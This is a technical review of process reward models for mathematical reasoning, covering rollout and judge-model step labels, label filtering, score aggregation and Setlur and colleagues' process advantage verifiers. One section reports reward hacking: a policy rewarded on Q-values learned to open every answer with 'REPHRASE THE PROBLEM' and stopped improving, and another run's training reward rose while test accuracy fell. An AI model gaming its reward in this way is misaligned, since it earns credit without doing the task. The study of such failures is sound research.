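To estimate how far a given count of successes can be trusted, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the count as binomial and the unknown success probability p as drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution. After k successes in N continuations, the updated distribution for p is Beta(a + k, b + N − k). If every value of p was equally likely beforehand (a = b = 1), the mean of the updated distribution is 0.2 after one success in eight and 0.8 after seven. Both steps get a hard label of 1, but the one with a single success is much more likely to be a mistake.

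### Why the problem and the completer matter

On hard problems, p is low even after correct steps, so good steps get labelled as wrong. On easy problems, p is high even after some wrong steps, because the completer can often work out the answer without relying on the earlier steps. Luo and colleagues tried to limit both errors by having the model attempt each problem 32 times and discarding those it always or never solved. The filter is loose, since a problem that the model solves 5% of the time has an 81% chance of passing. It also removes the hardest problems from the training data, where a verifier would be most useful.

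Results on ProcessBench suggest that how well rollout labels work depends heavily on problem difficulty. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team trained one verifier on 860,000 solutions with rollout labels and another on 264,000 with human labels from PRM800K. The rollout-trained verifier did better on the grade-school GSM8K cases, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2. On the olympiad-level Omni-MATH cases, its F1 was 19.8 against 44.3, and it accepted only 54.4% of the sound solutions, compared with 86.3% for the verifier trained on human labels. This low acceptance rate is what one would expect if many correct steps in its training data had been labelled as wrong.

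However, a verifier the same team trained on the public Math-Shepherd labels erred the other way, accepting 95.0% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions and locating only 4.0% of the errors. Those labels came from LLemma-7B, a weaker completer than the Qwen models, so they should have marked more correct steps as wrong. The Math-Shepherd data also covers different problems and solutions, so part of the failure may be generalisation error. The label arithmetic shows how mistakes arise, but it doesn't predict how a trained verifier will behave on a new test.

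A better completer is only a partial remedy. In the Math-Shepherd check, larger completers produced labels closer to the human ones, but the labels became markedly worse when the researchers removed the test questions from the completer's training data. Wang and colleagues concluded that a completer should learn the questions in advance. This is possible for a fixed training set but makes the method harder to extend to new problems.

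A stronger completer can also hide mistakes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how a completer that reflects on its work corrects an earlier wrong step and reaches the right answer, which makes the wrong step look sound. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 60% of the time instead of 30%, the step's soft label doubles although the step hasn't changed. Models trained to check and revise their own reasoning are therefore riskier completers in this respect, even though they fail less often after correct steps.

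### Hard labels, soft labels and cut-offs

Soft labels keep more information than hard ones, but results are mixed on whether they train better verifiers. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference. Luo and colleagues found a clear advantage for soft labels. Their verifiers classified 70.1% of test steps correctly after training on soft labels, 63.3% after training on hard labels, and 64.2% after training to compare pairs of steps.

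The Qwen team found that the advantage of hard labels over soft labels depended on how clean the data was. In its first trial, verifiers trained on hard and soft labels both averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, and their best-of-8 accuracy was 65.5% and 64.4% respectively. The team then compared the two kinds of label on 3 million samples, and again on the 1.5 million in which a judge model and the rollout labels agreed on where the error was. The difference was small before this filtering, but hard labels did substantially better on both tests afterwards.

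The team's explanation is that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label of 0.4 makes a correct step on a hard problem look more like a wrong one. The label is also unreliable when it is estimated from only eight continuations. Before filtering, other errors in the data may have hidden soft labels' disadvantage.

The filter could also favour hard labels. Once a judge model has confirmed the first error, the hard labels match its verdict, while the soft labels still vary with the completer's success rate. The loss function may matter too, since the Qwen team describes training with cross-entropy on hard labels and mean squared error on soft ones, whereas Luo's team used cross-entropy for both. Luo's team also used a small test set and didn't report how its steps were labelled. If those labels came from rollouts too, a verifier would score well by predicting the completer's success.

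Developers using hard labels could also require more than one successful continuation before marking a step correct. The Qwen team tried cut-offs from 1/8 to 7/8 on the 3 million samples, and the verifiers got worse on both tests as the cut-off rose. The team recommends marking a step wrong only if all eight continuations fail.

A single success is weak evidence that a step is correct, but a stricter rule also rejects more correct steps. If a step needs two successes out of eight instead of one, the wrong step with a 30% recovery rate passes 74% of the time, down from 94%. But the correct step with a 5% success rate fails 94% of the time, up from 66%. Whether the stricter rule helps depends on how common each kind of step is, and in the Qwen data it evidently did more harm than good.

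### Combining the step scores

In best-of-N, multiplying the step scores suits a verifier that scores each step's correctness. Each score from a rollout-trained verifier already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying the scores counts those steps more than once. If the estimated chance of success stays at 50% for four steps, the product is about 0.06.

The overlap can make a verifier choose the wrong solution. Suppose it gives these scores to two solutions:

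| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Wrong answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The product and the lowest score both rank the wrong answer higher, because the other solution scored low at the start. Those early scores are out of date by the last step, so the last score is the better guide.

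This is the Qwen team's argument for using the last score with rollout-trained verifiers, but the team's detailed results only partly support it. For the Qwen verifier trained on Math-Shepherd labels, best-of-8 accuracy was 65.4% with the last score, 64.9% with the lowest and 64.3% with the product. For RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, which another group trained with the Math-Shepherd method, the product was best at 64.9%, compared with 63.1% for the last score. When a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, the last score no longer led for the Qwen verifier either. One possible reason is that real verifiers make errors at individual steps, and using only the last score discards the evidence from the other steps.

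The two best-known rollout methods didn't use the last score either. Wang and colleagues used the lowest score, and Luo and colleagues multiplied the scores together. Both followed Lightman's team, who had trained their verifier on human judgments of correctness.

### A measure of correctness or a forecast of success

Much of the disagreement about labels and scores is about what a step verifier should measure. The Qwen team holds that it should judge whether the current step is correct. The team calls a model that predicts future success a value model, and argues that training a step verifier on rollout labels confuses the two. *SCAN* (2025) similarly argues that a verifier trained on such labels learns only how likely the completer is to reach the answer.

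A step's label doesn't always match its correctness. Expanding a product that should have stayed factored is correct algebra, but it may lower the completer's chance of finishing the problem. A wrong step barely lowers that chance if the completer can easily repair it. The label also depends on which completer is used, even though the step's correctness does not.

Setlur and colleagues argue instead that the purpose of step rewards is to help a model reach right answers, and that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way. Rollout labels are then useful because they estimate the probability that a given policy reaches the correct answer after taking a given step, known in reinforcement learning as a Q-value. On this view, a soft label of 0.30 for a wrong step is correct if the completer recovers from it 30% of the time.

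The test results fit both accounts. In the Qwen team's comparison, the verifier trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled solutions chose right answers slightly more often than the one trained on human labels (65.9% against 64.9%), but was much worse at locating errors. The team grants that forecasts may suit guided search, because the step that looks most correct doesn't always lead to the answer. But a forecast is a poor substitute for a judgment of correctness when the task is to check a proof or find the mistake in a calculation.

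A step's Q-value, the forecast of success after that step, depends partly on how promising the solution already was, so a poor step in a strong solution can score higher than a good step in a weak one. Setlur and colleagues therefore reward the change in the forecast rather than the forecast itself.

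## Rewarding progress as measured by a second model

In the final version of *Rewarding Progress* (ICLR 2025), Setlur and colleagues measure how much each step changes the chance of success under a second policy, the prover policy, rather than under the base policy they want to improve. A verifier that predicts this change is called a process advantage verifier (PAV).

### Q-values and advantages

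Let s be the problem together with the steps written so far, and let a be the next step. For a given policy,

Q(s, a) = the probability of reaching the correct answer after adding step a to s

V(s) = the average of Q(s, a) over the next steps that the policy might write

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the chance of success before a step, and the advantage, A(s, a), is how much the step changes that chance. If a policy succeeds 60% of the time from a partial solution and 55% of the time after adding a certain step, that step has an advantage of −0.05. A soft rollout label estimates Q(s, a), the chance of success after the step. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so subtracting the previous step's soft label from the current step's label gives an estimate of the current step's advantage.

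Setlur and colleagues show why the difference matters with a beam search that has room for two partial solutions. The base policy succeeds from the first 60% of the time and from the second 30% of the time. The search samples three possible next steps for each:

| Partial solution | Next step | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (V = 0.60) | 1a | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| | 1b | 0.50 | −0.10 |
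| | 1c | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Second (V = 0.30) | 2a | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| | 2b | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| | 2c | 0.25 | −0.05 |

Ranking by Q-value keeps steps 1c and 1a, even though 1a lowered the chance of success by 0.05, and drops step 2a, which raised it by 0.20. Step 1a ranks above 2a only because it started from a better position. Ranking by advantage would keep 2a and 1c.

Still, the Q-value ranking is reasonable. If the policy finished each surviving solution once, the chance of at least one right answer would be 1 − 0.30 × 0.45 = 86.5% with the Q-value ranking and 1 − 0.30 × 0.50 = 85% with the advantage ranking. Keeping 2a lowers the immediate chance of success slightly, but it keeps a second approach in the search. This helps if the search can improve that solution further, or if the estimated Q-values are wrong in a way that affects every step from the same partial solution. The argument for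 advantages therefore depends on the value of exploration, and only experiments can show whether that outweighs the immediate loss.

### Combining the two measures

Setlur's team keeps the Q-value and adds the advantage to it, so each step gets the score

Q_base(s, a) + α · A_prover(s, a).

The first term is the base policy's chance of success after the step, the second is the step's progress under the prover, and α sets the weight of progress. If the base policy were its own prover, any α above 0.2 would rank step 2a above step 1a in the example.

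In reinforcement learning, though, a base policy that is its own prover adds nothing. Its combined score is

Q_base + α · (Q_base − V_base) = (1 + α) · Q_base − α · V_base.

V_base is the same for every next step from a given position, so it doesn't affect which step training favours. The factor 1 + α acts like a higher learning rate. Apart from this scaling, the average update is the same as with outcome rewards alone. A different problem arises in search when the base policy almost always fails, because its Q-values, and therefore its advantages, are all near zero.

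In concurrent work, Kazemnejad and colleagues rewarded the base policy's own advantages, estimating them from fresh samples during training. In the October 2024 version of their paper, Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that this avoids the errors of a trained verifier, but argue from their theory and a toy experiment that a well-chosen prover produces much larger gains.

The training rule credits each step only with its own advantage. The prover's advantages from any point to the end of a solution add up to the final outcome (1 or 0) minus the prover's chance of success at that point. If the rule also credited a step with all later advantages, it would just reward the outcome, and the prover would make no difference.

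### Provers that are too weak or too strong

A prover is useful only if its chance of success depends on what the base policy has just written. The paper illustrates this with the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49, whose solution is x = 1, y = 7. One step correctly sets out to eliminate y, while another wrongly concludes that 10x + 9y = 25. A very capable prover gets the right answer after either step, because it can correct the error and solve the equations its own way, so both steps have an advantage near zero. A very weak prover fails after either step, so the advantages are again near zero. A prover of intermediate ability completes the correct solution but builds on the false equation, so its success rate differs between the two steps.

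Setlur and colleagues tested this idea on a toy task, using exact Q-values and advantages instead of a trained verifier. A small neural network had to write ten symbols containing a hidden sequence of five, and it got an outcome reward only for the whole sequence. The provers varied in strength, on a scale where the network started at about 5. The network reached 100% accuracy in under 1,000 training iterations when trained on the combined score with a prover of strength 10, but needed more than 10,000 with outcome rewards alone.

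Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped. The advantages of provers outside this range were close to zero at most positions. All the useful provers were stronger than the network at the start, although the network overtook the prover of strength 10 during training.

### The theorem and its two conditions

The paper's main theorem gives a lower bound on how much the base policy improves after one small update:

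improvement ≥ C · γ · (Var[A_prover] + E[A_prover · A_base]).

Here γ is the learning rate and C is a positive constant. The variance and the average E are taken over the base policy's possible next steps, then averaged over partial solutions. The first term is large when the prover distinguishes between these steps, meaning that its advantages vary widely across them. The second term measures alignment, and is positive when the prover and the base policy tend to benefit from the same steps and negative when they tend to benefit from opposite ones. Setlur's team calls a prover complementary if it distinguishes steps better than the base policy does and isn't too misaligned with it. The theorem assumes exact Q-values and advantages, and a policy whose probabilities can be adjusted separately at every position.

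The published proof appears to contain a sign error. It reverses a subtraction when it bounds the improvement by the change in the prover's average advantage. Calculating the improvement directly, for a small γ, gives

improvement ≈ γ · (Var[A_base] + E[A_prover · A_base]).

The variance here is the base policy's, so the prover contributes only through alignment. Suppose the base policy is equally likely to write either of two steps. Its advantages for them are +0.1 and −0.1, while the prover's are −0.3 and +0.3. The theorem's two terms are 0.09 and −0.03, and their positive sum suggests an improvement. But the update makes the second step more likely, which lowers the base policy's chance of success at this position by about 0.02γ.

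Most of the practical advice still holds after this correction. The alignment term is zero if the prover's advantages don't vary, so very weak and very strong provers still contribute nothing. A weak prover can still help a stronger base policy if the prover's success rate responds strongly to the right steps. However, the idea that large variation can make up for misalignment no longer holds.

### Best-of-K provers

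A simple way to get a prover is to give the base policy K attempts at finishing a solution and count it as successful if any attempt is right. As in best-of-N with a perfect verifier, its chance of success is

1 − (1 − Q)^K.

The table shows how this changes the gap between a poor step (Q = 0.05) and a better one (Q = 0.20). The last column gives the gap between two steps from which the base policy already does well.

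| Attempts K | After the poor step | After the better step | Gap | Gap between Q = 0.60 and Q = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.50 | under 0.001 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 | under 0.001 |

A few extra attempts greatly widen the gap in the prover's success rate between the two difficult positions. With 32 attempts, the gap shrinks again because the prover usually succeeds even after the poor step. When the base policy already does well, every extra attempt narrows the gap. The best number of attempts, K, therefore depends on how hard the problems are for the base policy.

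When Q is small compared with 1/K, best-of-K multiplies each Q-value by roughly K. Setlur and colleagues conclude from their theorem that the improvement can then grow with K², but in the corrected formula it grows only in proportion to K.

A best-of-K prover always ranks the next steps from one position in the same order as the base policy, because the formula rises with Q. It changes only the size of the gaps between their scores. But it can change the order of steps from different positions, which matters in beam search. In the earlier example, a best-of-4 prover with α = 0.5 gives combined scores of 0.71 for step 1c, 0.59 for step 2a and 0.54 for step 1a, so the search keeps 1c and 2a, one from each partial solution.

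A best-of-K prover doesn't need a second model. Once a verifier can predict the base policy's Q-values, a formula converts them into best-of-K values, and subtracting the previous step's value from the current step's gives the advantage.

### Training the verifier and dividing the sampling budget

The experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Setlur's team fine-tuned each on MATH to obtain three base policies, then trained verifiers starting from the 9B model. For each base policy, the team collected more than 300,000 partial solutions with estimated Q-values, which required about 6 million continuations at 20 per estimate.

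The researchers made the training data by sampling complete solutions, which they call seed traces, and then sampling continuations from the steps in them. Using beam search with the 9B base policy and a best-of-4 prover, they found that it was better to sample more seed traces when the budget was small and more continuations when it was large. The datasets ranged from 64,000 to about a million examples.

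A small dataset probably lacks variety, so new solutions help more than precise labels. Once there is enough variety, label noise becomes the bigger problem. Noise is particularly harmful to advantages because they are differences between two estimates. With 20 continuations and a Q-value near 0.3, the standard error is about 0.10 for one estimate and about 0.14 for the difference between two. A true advantage of 0.05 would be too small to detect from a single pair of labels. The verifier can learn it only by averaging over many similar steps.

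The researchers also tried to choose better places to sample from. They looked for wrong solutions that had passed through a promising position, and found the first later step from which the policy never succeeded, which they call the first pit. Training on the steps up to the first pit gave better search results than training on random traces, especially when there were few seed traces. OmegaPRM's search for the first error uses much the same idea.

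### Results in search

For each base policy, Setlur and colleagues compared beam search using the combined score against best-of-N using an outcome verifier. The beam search sampled three next steps for every partial solution. They used a validation set to choose α, settling on 0.5 for the 2B and 9B models and 0.2 for the 27B model. Beam search with the PAV did better on 500 MATH test problems at all three sizes.

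The paper gives two sets of figures for the saving in computation, which it defines as the computation used by best-of-128 divided by the computation beam search needs to reach the same accuracy.

| Base policy | Accuracy gain | Saving in the plotted results | Saving in the text of the results section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 10% | 5 times | 10 times |
| Gemma 9B | 10% | 2 times | 10 times |
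| Gemma 27B | 8% | 1.5 times | 5 times |

The abstract gives the saving as 1.5 to 5 times, the range in the plotted results, but a heading in the results section gives 5 to 10 times. The ICLR version didn't resolve this. It says the higher figures account for the extra candidates sampled in beam search, but including extra computation should reduce the saving. The lower range also appears in the conclusion and in the appendix on compute, so it is safer to quote.

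Most of the benefit came from guiding the search. The 9B model's PAV beat the outcome verifier by about 4% at N = 128 when the researchers used it only to choose among finished solutions. They also ran beam search with a verifier that predicted only the base policy's Q-values, as Snell and colleagues had done in 2024. Adding the prover's advantages made the search about eight times as efficient.

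Setlur's team attributes this gain to exploration, and there is some evidence for that. Beam search with the combined score was more likely to include at least one right answer among its final solutions. The combined score also beat a method from AlphaLLM, an earlier search system. That method favours positions where the next step could raise or lower the Q-value a lot. The team implemented it themselves and call the comparison preliminary.

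Another result suggests that part of the gain comes from correcting the verifier's mistakes. Halfway through a solution, the combined score predicted the final outcome better than the predicted Q-value. This couldn't happen if the Q-values were exact, since Q is by definition the base policy's chance of success. The prover in this test was best-of-4, so the combined score contained no information from another model. But it used the estimates for both the previous and current steps, which may have reduced the error. A more accurate Q-value verifier might therefore gain less from adding advantages.

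### Which provers worked best in search

For the 2B base policy, best-of-4 was the best prover at every beam size tested, ahead of both best-of-2 and best-of-32. The best-of-K table suggests why best-of-32 is too strong, but it also suggests that a K of about 8 would be better than 4 for the pair of difficult steps. Real solutions mix difficult and easy positions, and a smaller K preserves the differences between steps at the easy ones.

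The team also tested different pairings of Gemma provers and base policies, with a beam size of 16. The 9B prover was best for the 2B base policy, and the 27B prover was best for the 9B base policy. For the 27B base policy, the weaker 9B prover beat the 27B one. The researchers attribute this to the 9B model being better at distinguishing between the steps the 27B model writes.

How surprising this result is depends on which version of the paper describes the setup correctly. In October 2024, Setlur and colleagues described the provers as the fine-tuned models themselves. If so, the 27B base policy was its own prover in the losing case, a choice the paper argues against. The ICLR text describes the provers as best-of-4 versions of the models. If that is right, the 27B prover was stronger than the base policy, and the result is better evidence that a prover can be too strong.

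### Results in reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues first trained the 2B and 9B base policies further on their own correct solutions. They then compared training on outcome rewards with training on the combined score. The weight α was much larger than in search, at 5 for the 2B model and 3 for the 9B model.

Training on the combined score raised accuracy by 11% for the 2B model and 15% for the 9B model. Final accuracy on the 500 test problems was about 25.8% and 55.7%, and it varied by less than 0.3 points across three runs. Both models finished more than 7% ahead of models trained on outcomes alone, according to the main text, but the appendix lists 6% for the 9B model. The 2B model needed a sixth of the iterations to match the accuracy of outcome-only training, and the 9B model needed a fifth.

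The PAV reduced computation by less than it reduced iterations because it scored each step separately, about ten times per solution. For the 2B model, the researchers estimate that reaching the same accuracy took 2.5 × 10^18 operations with the PAV and 5.9 × 10^18 with outcome rewards, about 2.4 times as many. These estimates cover only the reinforcement learning. They exclude the computation used to sample millions of continuations for the labels, which the reductions in training make up for only if developers reuse the verifier.

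The fine-tuned 2B model was the best prover for both base policies, better than the 9B model even for training the 9B model. Both base policies soon became stronger than their provers, but the fixed verifiers continued to help. A weak teacher usually limits its student in imitation learning, whereas a prover only has to provide a useful comparison between steps.

Given up to 128 attempts per problem, the 2B model trained on the combined score also solved over 7% more problems than the model trained on outcomes. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained model did worse than the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that its answers had become too similar. Unlike an outcome reward, the combined score can favour a good step in a solution that reaches a wrong answer.

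### The policy that learned to rephrase the question

In another experiment, Setlur and colleagues replaced the prover's advantage with its Q-value, so that the reward became Q_base + α · Q_prover. In several training runs with a strong prover, the base policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and became stuck there.

Suppose a strong prover solves a problem 90% of the time, whether or not it starts from a restatement of the question. Restating the question then has a Q-value of 0.9 and an advantage of zero, so a reward based on the Q-value gives a high reward to a step that makes no progress. Rewarding the advantage instead removes the incentive to pad a solution, because empty steps add nothing to the total.

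Switching from advantages to Q-values matters in practice because training samples only a few of the possible next steps. The two differ by V_prover, which is the same for every next step from a given position, so an algorithm that compared all possible steps would treat them alike. When only a few are sampled, a high Q-value reinforces whichever step the policy happened to write, even if every alternative would have earned as much.

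The paper prints four of the resulting answers. In one, the policy sets up the right formula for the number of ways to choose a committee of 4 from 25 people, but calculates 104,005 instead of 12,650. Two others are also wrong. The fourth correctly gives the sum of five consecutive integers starting at n as 5n + 10. The policy could still solve some problems, but it had stopped improving.

The researchers saw a similar collapse when they rewarded each step with the Q-value of the original base policy. Accuracy on test problems fell quickly while the training reward kept rising, which is typical of reward hacking. But such rewards don't always fail. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues had improved Mistral-7B with step rewards based on rollout labels. The two experiments used different models and training procedures, and it isn't clear which difference mattered.

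Setlur's team also tried to make a strong prover useful by giving it more credit for finishing in fewer steps. A good step from the base policy should leave less work and so earn a higher score. But the adjusted 9B prover still did worse than the ordinary 2B prover for training the 2B model. The researchers explain that a strong prover tends to ignore the partial solution and start again, so it needs about the same number of steps whether or not the base policy's step was good.

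### Other models and untested conditions

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) later tested progress labels on different models, as a baseline for its own labelling method. The team took 80,000 solutions from the Math-Shepherd data and estimated Q-values with Qwen3-8B-Base, using eight continuations per step. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model as the prover, with four continuations per step. They then trained one 4-billion-parameter verifier on the combined scores and another on ordinary rollout labels for the same solutions.

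| Test | Rollout labels | Progress labels |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench F1 (average) | 27.7 | 36.6 |
| PRMBench | 38.8 | 49.6 |
| Best-of-8 accuracy on MATH500 (%) | 45.4 | 47.2 |

Progress labels did better on all three tests, though the best-of-8 difference was only nine problems out of 500. They also required generating 2.38 times as many tokens. Both ProcessBench scores are low compared with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's 73.5, even though Lee and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on each dataset.

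The better ProcessBench score is notable because Setlur and colleagues didn't design progress rewards to locate errors. It may be better because a wrong step lowers the chance of success, which produces a negative advantage at that step. The Q-value is low there too, but it usually stays low afterwards, so it locates the error less precisely. The score is evidence that the labels are useful outside the Gemma models. It doesn't test the main claims about search and reinforcement learning, because Lee's team used its verifiers only on finished solutions.

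The evidence for those claims comes from MATH problems and Gemma models, which solved between about a quarter and a little over half of the problems after reinforcement learning. The study didn't cover other subjects, much harder problems or current reasoning models. It also trained new verifiers for each base policy, so it didn't test whether a PAV works on solutions by an unrelated model. The verifiers continued to help as the base policies changed during reinforcement learning, which is a little evidence that a PAV could. But the training penalised moving too far from the starting policy, which limited how unfamiliar the solutions could become.

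Advantages could be harder to measure with current reasoning models. The reinforcement-learning runs limited answers to 512 tokens, whereas reasoning models often write much longer traces. A model that usually recovers from a wrong step also has the same weakness as an overly strong prover, because its success rate is similar after good and bad steps. Harder problems would restore the difference, but the labels still require known answers.

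There is also no general method for choosing a prover. Setlur and colleagues found by trial that best-of-4 worked well in search and a small fixed model worked well in training. A good prover may become less useful as the base policy improves. They suggest training the prover and the base policy together, as opponents in a two-player game, but describe this as largely an open question.

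## Labels from judge models, outcome signals and agreement

Rollout and progress labels both need an answer key and many sampled continuations. Other methods use a language model to judge each step, derive step scores from a model that learned only from final answers, or look for agreement among many machine judgments. Some of these need no answer key.

| Source of labels | What goes in | What comes out | What it assumes |
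|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | A problem and a solution | A verdict on each step | The judge can recognise errors in this kind of work |
| Judge with a reference | The same, plus a correct worked solution | A verdict on each step, with reasons | The reference is right and the judge can match steps written differently |
| Final answers only | Solutions marked right or wrong as a whole | A reward for each step | Training on whole solutions teaches a model which steps mattered |
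| Change in answer probability | A solution, the correct answer and some wrong ones | A score for each step | A good step makes the right answer more likely before the solution is finished |
| Repeated judging | A problem and a solution | A majority verdict on each step | The judge's mistakes vary between attempts |
| Joint scoring | A batch of unmarked solutions | The position of the first error in each | Labels that a model finds plausible together are usually right |

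### Judge models compared with rollouts and people

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling continuations from each step and once by having a general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge whether each step was correct. The team trained one verifier on each set of labels, a third on about 264,000 human-labelled solutions from PRM800K, and a fourth on the public Math-Shepherd data. The table gives their F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench and their best-of-8 accuracy.

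| Labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

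On GSM8K, the grade-school part of ProcessBench, the verifier trained on rollout labels did best and the one trained on the judge's labels did worst. On the olympiad problems, the verifier trained on the judge's labels scored about twice as high as the one trained on rollout labels. The verifier trained on human labels did best on every part except GSM8K, even though its training set was the smallest and covered only MATH problems. A verifier can therefore learn something from good labels that carries over to harder problems, and larger sets of worse labels didn't make up for the difference.

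Only the comparison between the judge and the Qwen rollouts uses the same solutions for both. PRM800K contains different problems, and GPT-4 wrote its solutions, most of which Lightman's team picked for their convincing errors. That choice of material may explain some of the human labels' lead. ProcessBench's labels are also human, so a verifier trained on human labels may have an advantage in borderline cases, such as a missing justification.

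The verifier trained on the judge's labels was lenient. It accepted about 95% or more of the sound solutions in every part of ProcessBench but located only 22.3% of the errors in the Omni-MATH part. The judge's average F1 was 61.2, compared with 46.5 for the verifier, so bad labels account for only part of the verifier's errors. The verifier lacked much of the judge's ability, perhaps because a judge can write out its checks, while this kind of verifier must give a score immediately.

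### Keeping only the solutions on which two methods agree

Errors in rollout labels and judge labels have different causes. A completer may fail after a sound step or recover from a bad one, whereas a judge may overlook an error or reject a valid but unfamiliar argument. The Qwen team used this difference to filter its data, keeping a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step or neither found one.

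About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this consensus filter. A verifier trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed. The filter made training more efficient, but it didn't reduce the amount of labelling, because every solution needed both kinds of label before the team could decide whether to keep it.

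Suppose two methods each label nine-step solutions, choosing from ten possible labels, one for each step and one for "no error". Each method is right 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the other's and spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. Both are right on 36% of solutions, and they give the same wrong label on 0.4 × 0.4 / 9, or about 1.8%. A filter that keeps only the solutions on which they agree would keep about 38% of them, and 95% of those would have the right label.

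If both methods make the same mistake in one solution out of five, while each is still right 60% of the time overall, the filter keeps about 66% of the solutions, but only 69% of those have the right label. A filter that keeps more data is therefore not necessarily working better.

To train its two released verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the team began with about 500,000 problems with known answers. Qwen models generated six to eight solutions to each problem, and the team sampled eight continuations from every step. It used hard labels and then applied the consensus filter, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The 7B verifier averages 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72B verifier averages 78.3.

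Even the smaller released verifier beats the judge that helped label its data, scoring 82.4 against 76.2 on GSM8K and 66.3 against 52.2 on Omni-MATH. This is the best evidence that agreement between two kinds of label can remove a judge's mistakes. However, in the trial with 860,000 solutions, the verifier trained on data filtered this way only matched the one trained on the judge's labels, so the filter can't explain the whole improvement. The released verifiers were also trained on a larger dataset, which probably helped.

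### Judging against a reference solution

Many mathematics datasets include a worked solution as well as an answer, but rollout methods use only the answer. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) gives a judge model the whole reference solution, along with the problem, the solution to be marked and a few worked examples of marking. For each step, the judge identifies the relevant parts of the problem and the reference, explains its assessment, names the type of any error and gives a verdict. It marks all the steps in a single generation.

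The solver's solution and the reference rarely divide the work in the same way. When one combines two calculations into a single step, the judge has to compare that step with two steps in the other. The judge is prompted to accept valid alternatives, but it might still mark down a correct method because it looks nothing like the reference.

Rizvi and colleagues trained a Llama 3 verifier with 8 billion parameters on these labels and used it to choose among 20 solutions per problem. It did only slightly better than an outcome verifier on GSM8K (80.0% to 79.7%) and MATH500 (20.9% to 20.2%). Majority voting did better than both on MATH500, at 23.4%. The verifier's lead over the outcome verifier was larger on questions that combine facts from several texts (34.9% to 33.4%) and on spatial reasoning (43.7% to 41.7%).

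The stronger argument for the method is its efficiency. Rizvi and colleagues report competitive results with 2.3 times fewer tokens than labelling by tree search, and good generalisation to ProcessBench with about 16% as many training samples as other verifiers used. They also checked labels by hand and found that the two methods tend to make different kinds of mistake, so combining them might help. But the method needs a worked solution, which is harder to obtain than an answer, and they tested it only with clean reference solutions from existing datasets.

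### Step rewards from final answers alone

The simplest way to avoid labelling each step separately is to give every step the same label as the final answer. *FreePRM* (2025) starts this way, so all four steps of the marble solution, including the digit-cancelling, would start out labelled correct. Many labels assigned this way are wrong, so the verifier can also assign probability to a third "buffer" option when it is unclear whether a step is correct.

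Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train on whole solutions too, but obtain a separate reward for each step. They use two language models. One, π, is trained, while the other, π_ref, is a fixed reference. The reward for a complete solution y is

r(y) = β · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where β is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments. If l is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training loss can be

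−[l · log σ(r) + (1 − l) · log(1 − σ(r))],

where σ converts the reward to a number between 0 and 1. Training makes right solutions more probable under π than under the reference, and wrong solutions less probable.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each successive token, so the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Let q_t be this sum, multiplied by β, up to the end of step t. The reward for step t is then

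q_t − q_(t−1) = β · log[π(step t | earlier text) / π_ref(step t | earlier text)].

If the trained model gives a step a probability of 2% and the reference gives it 10%, the step's reward is 0.05 × log(0.02/0.10), or about −0.08. The score comes from the two models' probabilities, so nobody has to label the steps.

To see what q_t measures, consider every way in which the reference model could finish a partial solution. Average the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over these endings, weighting each by its probability under the reference. The reference's probabilities for the endings cancel, and the trained model's probabilities for them add up to 1. Only the ratio for the partial solution remains, so

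q_t = β · log E[exp(r(y)/β)].

Like a rollout label, this averages over possible endings, but it requires no sampling. For a given reward r, a very large β makes it the ordinary average, like a soft label, while a very small β makes it the reward of the best ending, like a hard label. Yuan and colleagues argue that an intermediate β should avoid the errors of both kinds of label.

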